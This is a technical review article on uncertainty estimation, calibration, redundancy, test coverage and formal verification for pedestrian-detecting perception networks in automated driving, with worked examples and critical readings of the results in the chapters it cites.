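Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the scene, the sensor or the labels. For example, a distant figure may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell whether it is a person or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training. For example, a person on an unusual mobility scooter may be clearly visible but unlike anything in the training data. More examples of such scooters would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more images of equally tiny figures would not make those figures identifiable.

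Ambiguous labels also create data noise. One of the survey's examples is the probabilistic U-Net, which generates several segmentations of the same image. Researchers tested it on street scenes with artificial ambiguities, such as whether a large BMW counts as a car or a van. The network reproduced the alternatives more reliably than competing methods.

Bayesian neural networks address model ignorance by replacing the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. Bayes' theorem gives this distribution as

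p(W | D) = p(D | W) · p(W) / p(D),

where W stands for the weights and D for the training data. The prior p(W) is the plausibility of the weights before training, and p(D | W) is the probability of the data given those weights. The remaining term, p(D), only scales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The 2021 text of the survey calls p(D) the prior, and the book version repeats the slip.

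Suppose only two sets of weights, A and B, are possible, and both are equally plausible before seeing the data. If the data are four times as probable under A, then A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2. If A gives an image a pedestrian score of 0.9 and B gives it 0.4, the combined prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both give an image 0.9, the standard deviation is zero.

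A real network has millions of weights, and many combinations of them fit the data almost equally well, so nobody can calculate the distribution over the weights exactly. Some approximations treat the weights as independent, while others explore only the neighbourhood of one trained solution.

### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper approximation that needs only small changes to an ordinary network:

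1. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step.
2. In use, it continues to do so, whereas ordinary dropout would now leave all units on.
3. It runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a new random selection.
4. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of model ignorance.

Scores of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90 would suggest that the network has learned enough about such images, while widely differing scores such as 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75 would suggest that it has not.

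Houben and colleagues estimate that the repeated passes multiply the computation by 20 to 100. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, running them in sequence takes 0.4 to 2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 to 28 metres. The passes can run in parallel only on hardware with spare capacity. Applying dropout only to the last layer reduces the factor to between 2 and 10, because the program computes the earlier layers once, but the spread then no longer reflects uncertainty about those layers.

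The survey also cites evidence that dropout can leave a network confident in wrong predictions. The subnetworks that dropout samples all come from one trained network and share most of its weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

A deep ensemble avoids much of this sharing. Engineers train several networks separately, for example from different random starting points, so that the networks settle on different solutions. They then average the outputs and measure uncertainty by how much the outputs disagree. Houben and colleagues call ensembles the state of the art for estimating uncertainty. The training, storage and computation required grow in proportion to the number of networks.

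Some methods reduce the computation needed to train or run an ensemble. Snapshot ensembles keep several versions of a network from one training run, which shortens training but doesn't reduce computation in the car. Distillation trains a single network to imitate the ensemble, with some loss of performance. Networks can also share their early layers. Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and Weber tried this in another of the book's chapters, with one expert network for highways and one for cities, combined by a third component. Sharing layers made each expert better on the other's scenes but made the combined model worse, apparently because the experts were no longer specialised enough.

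Burton and colleagues favour dropout for embedded use because they consider its overhead acceptable compared with ensembles or full Bayesian networks. The survey's figures only partly support this. Twenty passes with dropout take more computation than an ensemble of five networks. Dropout clearly needs less memory and training, since there is only one network to store and train, and last-layer dropout can also be faster. A team with room for several networks on the car's computer therefore has good reason to try an ensemble first.

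The gradient can also indicate uncertainty. The program treats the network's prediction as correct and calculates how much the weights would have to change to fit it. A large change suggests that the prediction conflicts with what the network has learned. Calculating this for every pixel of a segmentation is too slow, but it may be feasible for object detection. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues found that these scores were uncorrelated with output-based scores in object detectors, and that combining the two improved the uncertainty estimates.

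### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. If a network is well calibrated, a planner that receives a confidence of 0.9 can expect 90 of 100 such predictions to be correct. Modern networks tend to be overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and take the weighted average of the differences:

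ECE = Σ (Nₘ / N) · |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|,

where Nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total.

This average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a detector draws 50 large and 50 small boxes, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 48 of the large and 32 of the small ones are correct. In total, 80 of the 100 boxes are correct, so the ECE is zero. But 96 per cent of the large boxes and 64 per cent of the small ones are correct, so the confidence is 0.16 too low for the large boxes and 0.16 too high for the small ones. A planner would rely too much on the small boxes, which often contain distant people or children. In the Lamarr Institute's article, Houben and Mock give the extreme case of a system that detects all women and no men, where a constant confidence of 50 per cent could still be correct overall.

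Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues address this with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which also sorts boxes by class, position and size. It replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object closely enough. In the example, separate bins for large and small boxes give a D-ECE of 0.16. The final formula in their chapter weights each bin by 1/Nₘ, which would give nearly empty bins the most influence. An earlier step uses the bin's probability, so the 1/Nₘ is probably a misprint.

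Two methods of correcting confidence scores were tested on trained detectors. Ordinary logistic calibration passes the confidence through an S-shaped curve fitted to separate images. The position-dependent version also uses the position and size of the box. In one street scene, the detector gave two cyclists a confidence of 99 per cent each. The ordinary correction lowered these to 88 and 87 per cent, and the position-dependent one to 95 and 85 per cent.

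The table shows results for logistic calibration. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better throughout.

| Detector and images | ECE-style error, confidence bins only: before → after ordinary correction (%) | D-ECE with position and size: before → after position-dependent correction (%) | Brier score: none / ordinary / position-dependent |
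|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.8 → 4.4 | 7.5 → 3.1 | 0.206 / 0.158 / 0.175 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 10.1 → 4.5 | 4.3 → 3.1 | 0.171 / 0.161 / 0.177 |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 10.8 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 4.6 | 0.146 / 0.125 / 0.134 |

The case for some correction is strong, but it is weaker for the position-dependent version. The ordinary correction has the better Brier score in every row, and for RetinaNet the position-dependent version is worse than no correction. The chapter's tables also omit the most useful comparison, the D-ECE with position and size after the ordinary correction. Its error maps for pedestrians suggest that the ordinary correction already removes much of the error near the image edges.

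A low D-ECE can reflect too little data rather than good calibration, especially for the rare positions and sizes that the measure should help to check. In the first row, the uncalibrated Faster R-CNN's score falls from 17.8 with confidence bins alone to 7.5 when position and size are added, although finer bins should usually reveal more error. Five bins for each of five quantities make 3,125 bins per class, and Küppers and colleagues ignored any bin with fewer than eight boxes, so many boxes probably dropped out of the sum. For a safety argument, a few broad groups chosen in advance, such as small boxes near the roadside, would give a more reliable check.

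Correcting for position did help in instance segmentation, where the network outlines each object separately. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, the position-dependent correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.76, while the ordinary correction left it unchanged.

A person without a predicted box does not count toward D-ECE, as in the older benchmark for unknown objects, so a detector that misses half the pedestrians in view can still have a D-ECE of zero.

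## Plausibility checks, redundancy and verification

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the car can notice only by comparing the detector's output with something else, such as the previous video frame, a second output or a second sensor. A confidence score doesn't help, because the detector drew no box for it to apply to.

### Plausibility checks

At 25 frames per second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 centimetres between two video frames. So if a segmentation network finds a person in frames 1, 2 and 4 but not in frame 3, it has probably made a mistake in frame 3. A network that processes each image separately doesn't use the neighbouring frames. Houben and colleagues describe two ways of using them. Some networks take a sequence of frames as input, but they need video for training and often more memory. Other methods keep the existing network, estimate how the image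 has moved since the last frame, shift the earlier internal features to match and combine them with the current ones. These methods usually require no retraining.

Neither approach helps if the network misses a person in every frame, because the output is then consistent and wrong. Combining frames can also delay the response to a real change, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

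Comparing two outputs of one network can also reveal errors. A multi-task network shares its early layers between several tasks and has a separate final part, or head, for each. If one head estimates depth and another segments the image, a sharp jump in depth should coincide with a boundary between classes. If the depth map shows an upright shape where the segmentation shows only road, one of them is wrong. The survey describes penalizing violations of this rule during training, but a car could also apply the rule while driving.

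The rule is only approximate, since two pedestrians standing one behind the other produce a jump in depth without a change of class. A worse problem is that both heads depend on the same features, so if the shared layers fail to detect a distant pedestrian, both outputs will show an empty road. Sharing does help in training. In the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, Klingner and Fingscheidt show that learning depth as a second task makes a segmentation network more robust to noise and attacks, without extra labels.

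An observer is a separate program that monitors a network's inputs and outputs without access to its interior. Some observers alter the input, as perturbation-based attribution does, which is awkward to do while driving. Others compare current data with the training data. One measure for this is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are training images, y and y′ are recent images, k measures the similarity of two images and E is the average over pairs. If both collections come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. Snow changes every recent image and should raise the value, but one strange object in an ordinary street hardly affects it. An observer of this kind also gives no warning when the network errs in a scene that looks familiar.

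*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects one network detects in camera images with those another detects in lidar data. The monitor uses the car's speed, steering angle and dimensions to calculate the area that matters for safety, and compares only the objects inside it. If the two networks disagree, the car can start a fallback manoeuvre. Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and evaluated it qualitatively, so they do not report how often it catches missed objects. The monitor cannot detect a pedestrian whom both networks miss, so its value depends on how often the networks fail together.

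### What redundancy is worth

Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 in a million. If the second detector misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

For two detectors with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is

ρ·p·(1 − p) + p²,

where ρ is the correlation of their errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the detectors always fail together. The example with 1 joint miss in 10,000 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

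In another chapter of the book, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic studied what this means for testing. In 2019, Germany had one road death per 250 million kilometres driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate of fatal accidents is below a limit p per kilometre, a test without a fatal accident must cover about 3/p kilometres. At a rate of p, the probability of driving N kilometres without a fatal accident is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 0.05 when N is about 3/p.

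In the most favourable scenario, the car must be ten times as safe as a human driver, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths. The limit for perception errors is then one death in 5 billion kilometres, and the test has to cover 15 billion kilometres. Labelling one image every 10 metres would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

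Two redundant subsystems could reduce the distance enormously, but only if their errors are almost independent. The table converts the chapter's image counts into kilometres. The last two rows apply the chapter's formula to correlations from its experiments.

| System under test | Error correlation | Test distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| One system | – | 15 billion |
| Two subsystems | 0 | 0.5 million |
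| Two subsystems | 0.01 | 370 million |
| Two subsystems | 0.25 | 9 billion |
| Two subsystems | 0.58 | 21 billion |

The last distance is longer than the distance for a single system because the calculation assumes a separate test for each subsystem, at a stricter confidence level. Engineers can't simply assume a low correlation either, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving it would take about as much data as the original test.

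The researchers measured how strongly errors correlate between pairs of small image classifiers. The networks learned to recognise handwritten letters (EMNIST) or objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the researchers varied the training data, architecture and initialisation method. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or initialisation method made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58 and the measured error rate of about 10 per cent, one network misreads roughly 62 per cent of the letters that the other misreads.

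Errors on the images where the networks had the highest confidence had a correlation close to 1, even when the networks were trained on separate data. Some of these images may have been mislabeled. But if the errors are real, neither a confidence threshold nor a second network would detect them.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising each network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to 72 per cent.

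Giving the networks different inputs worked better. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks given identical images of letters. Part of the difference may come from the change of dataset, because the chapter reports no control in which all five networks were given the digits from the same angle. Cameras and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, but fog or a parked van can obstruct both sensors.

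The chapter concludes that this kind of redundancy might reduce the required data by a factor of ten at most. This is a strong argument against multiplying two miss rates in a safety case without measuring how often the detectors fail together. The size of the effect is less certain for cars, because the experiments used simple classifiers that misclassified roughly 10 to 30 per cent of images, whereas a safety case concerns very rare errors.

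### Searching for failures

Houben and colleagues focus on verification in the sense of ISO 26262, such as testing whether a detector finds 99 per cent of upright pedestrians within 50 metres. Validation, which would involve checking whether the requirement should also cover people lying on the road, usually takes extensive driving in real conditions. In machine learning, "validation" often just means measuring performance on a chosen dataset.

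Random driving rarely produces the most informative failures, so engineers also search for corner cases, which the survey defines as inputs that make the AI function behave wrongly or unexpectedly. Metamorphic testing searches for them without labels. The tester changes an image in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the network's output shows that effect. *DeepTest*, a framework covered in the survey, checks that changing the contrast does not alter the steering angle. A violation reveals an error, but a network that overlooks a cyclist in both versions of an image still passes.

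Differential testing gives the same image to several networks and looks for disagreements. *DeepXplore* starts with an image on which three networks agree and gradually changes it to increase the difference between their class probabilities. When their labels differ, at least one network must be wrong. The method cannot find errors that all the networks share, and the correlations measured by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that such errors are common.

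Simulation avoids this limitation because the simulator has the true position of every object. One method in the survey compares the true positions of simulated vehicles with the positions their AI drivers perceive, and records conflicts such as collisions. But a simulator contains only the objects and behaviour that someone has built into it. Also, a corner case for one network may be harmless for another.

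### Test coverage

A test team also needs to know when to stop and which tests are missing. The survey distinguishes three kinds of coverage:

- **Coverage of situations** uses a list of meaningful factors, such as weather, lighting and posture, and counts which combinations the tests include. It leaves out any factor that nobody put on the list.
- **Coverage of learned features** divides up the internal representation of the network, or of a second model, and counts which regions the test images reach. The regions may have no clear meaning for a person.
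- **Neuron coverage** counts which neurons, or combinations of neurons, the tests activate. It imitates code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes.

Neuron coverage is easy to calculate, but a test set that activates every neuron may still miss relevant situations. Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues examined it in the book with VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 to 82 per cent accuracy. They counted a neuron as covered if at least one test image gave it a non-zero output. A few images were enough for high coverage. In the first layer of an untrained network, each random image covered about half of the remaining neurons, so ten images would cover 99.9 per cent of the layer. In the trained network, random noise covered more neurons than real photographs did, so a team that maximised coverage could end up with a worse test set.

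Stricter criteria quickly become unmanageable. VGG16 has about 316,000 neurons by the chapter's count, but 8.2 billion pairs of neurons in adjacent layers.

A second experiment tested whether full coverage is possible. The researchers trained a network with 28 hidden neurons to count how many of four numbers between −1 and 1 are positive, and it reached 99.5 per cent accuracy. They then used a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting given conditions or proves that none exists. With no limits on the input, six inputs were enough to activate every neuron. When the input numbers had to stay between −1 and 1, the solver proved that some neurons in the second and third hidden layers could never become active.

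Sampling could not have revealed this. With inputs from a wider range, 100 million random samples still missed neurons that the solver had activated. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether incomplete coverage of a large network means that tests are missing or that the remaining neurons are unreachable.

Inputs outside the intended range raise coverage but make poor tests, because errors on them reveal little about how the system behaves under the conditions engineers designed it for. When the solver searched for inputs that switched every neuron both on and off, seven of the ten it produced lay outside this range. The network's loss on each of the seven was at least ten times the highest loss in training.

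Later research has not resolved the problems with neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises a leading criterion called Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. The criterion's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42 per cent. The criterion also has no maximum value, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

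*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that choosing tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient. There is better evidence for narrower coverage measures. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more of the pathways rated as critical failed more often, with a significant correlation for every model. Kim and colleagues cite similar support for measuring coverage of combinations of learned input features. Such measures may help a team find failures, but a correlation with failures does not show that a test set is complete.

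### Formal proof

A test covers selected images, while a proof can cover every input in a defined set. Nobody can formally define the set of all images that show a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the result. For an image x of class c, the verifier has to show that

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′)

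for every other class j and every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. Here f_j is the network's score for class j.

A verifier can calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the correct class leads by 1.5 − a − b. Each neuron can reach 1, so these limits allow a lead as low as −0.5 and don't show that the correct class always wins. The verifier then considers positive and negative x separately. One neuron outputs 0 in each case, so the lead is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 neurons whose limits allow both zero and positive outputs may produce about a billion cases.

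An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks the progress of such methods. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which runs on a graphics processor and combines calculated limits with splitting, came first. The 2026 problems included a vision transformer and VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form and is probably the largest vision network in the competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

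Formal verification is less advanced for object detectors than for classifiers. The competition's version of the YOLO detector has a much smaller feature extractor than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a Cityscapes image has about 775 times as many. According to *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on object detection in sonar images, formally verifying detectors of realistic size was infeasible in most cases. The property it defines also covers only predicted boxes. Noise must not push a box below the confidence threshold or change its class, but a detector that gives a person no box to begin with does not violate the property.

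A proof may also not hold on the car's computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 because the earlier tolerance for rounding could let two contradictory answers both count as correct. Like a robustness test, a proof therefore has to apply to the compressed network with its actual rounding. Even then, it would cover only small changes to the chosen images, not new scenes the car encounters.

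### End-to-end driving models

The survey assumes that a separate perception network passes its results to a planner. An end-to-end model instead maps sensor data directly to a planned path or to steering and braking. Without a list of detected objects, engineers cannot measure how often the model misses pedestrians or compare camera detections with lidar detections. They can add output heads that predict depth or objects, but correct predictions do not prove that the model used this information to plan its path.

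Checks that need only the inputs and the driving output still apply to an end-to-end model. The contrast rule in *DeepTest*, for example, concerns a steering angle, which such a model outputs directly. Observers can still compare camera images with the training data, and a simulator can record collisions. Differential testing becomes harder to interpret, because two models may pass an obstacle on different sides and both be safe. A formal requirement such as "do not brake harder than a given limit" is easy to write, but "brake for pedestrians" is as hard to specify as before.

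Engineers could also keep a separate perception system as a monitor. It would detect objects, for example with lidar, and reject any planned path that runs into one. Aslam and colleagues describe earlier work that similarly monitored a complete lane-changing function, checking whether the function behaved correctly and whether the car was in a familiar environment. Engineers would need separate evidence that the perception monitor is safe, and it might make errors at the same time as the driving model.

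Test distance also remains a problem. If the test covers the whole driving system, perception is no longer limited to half of the acceptable risk, so the favourable estimate by Gottschalk and colleagues falls from 15 to 7.5 billion kilometres. But a single model has no redundant subsystems that engineers could test separately to shorten that distance.
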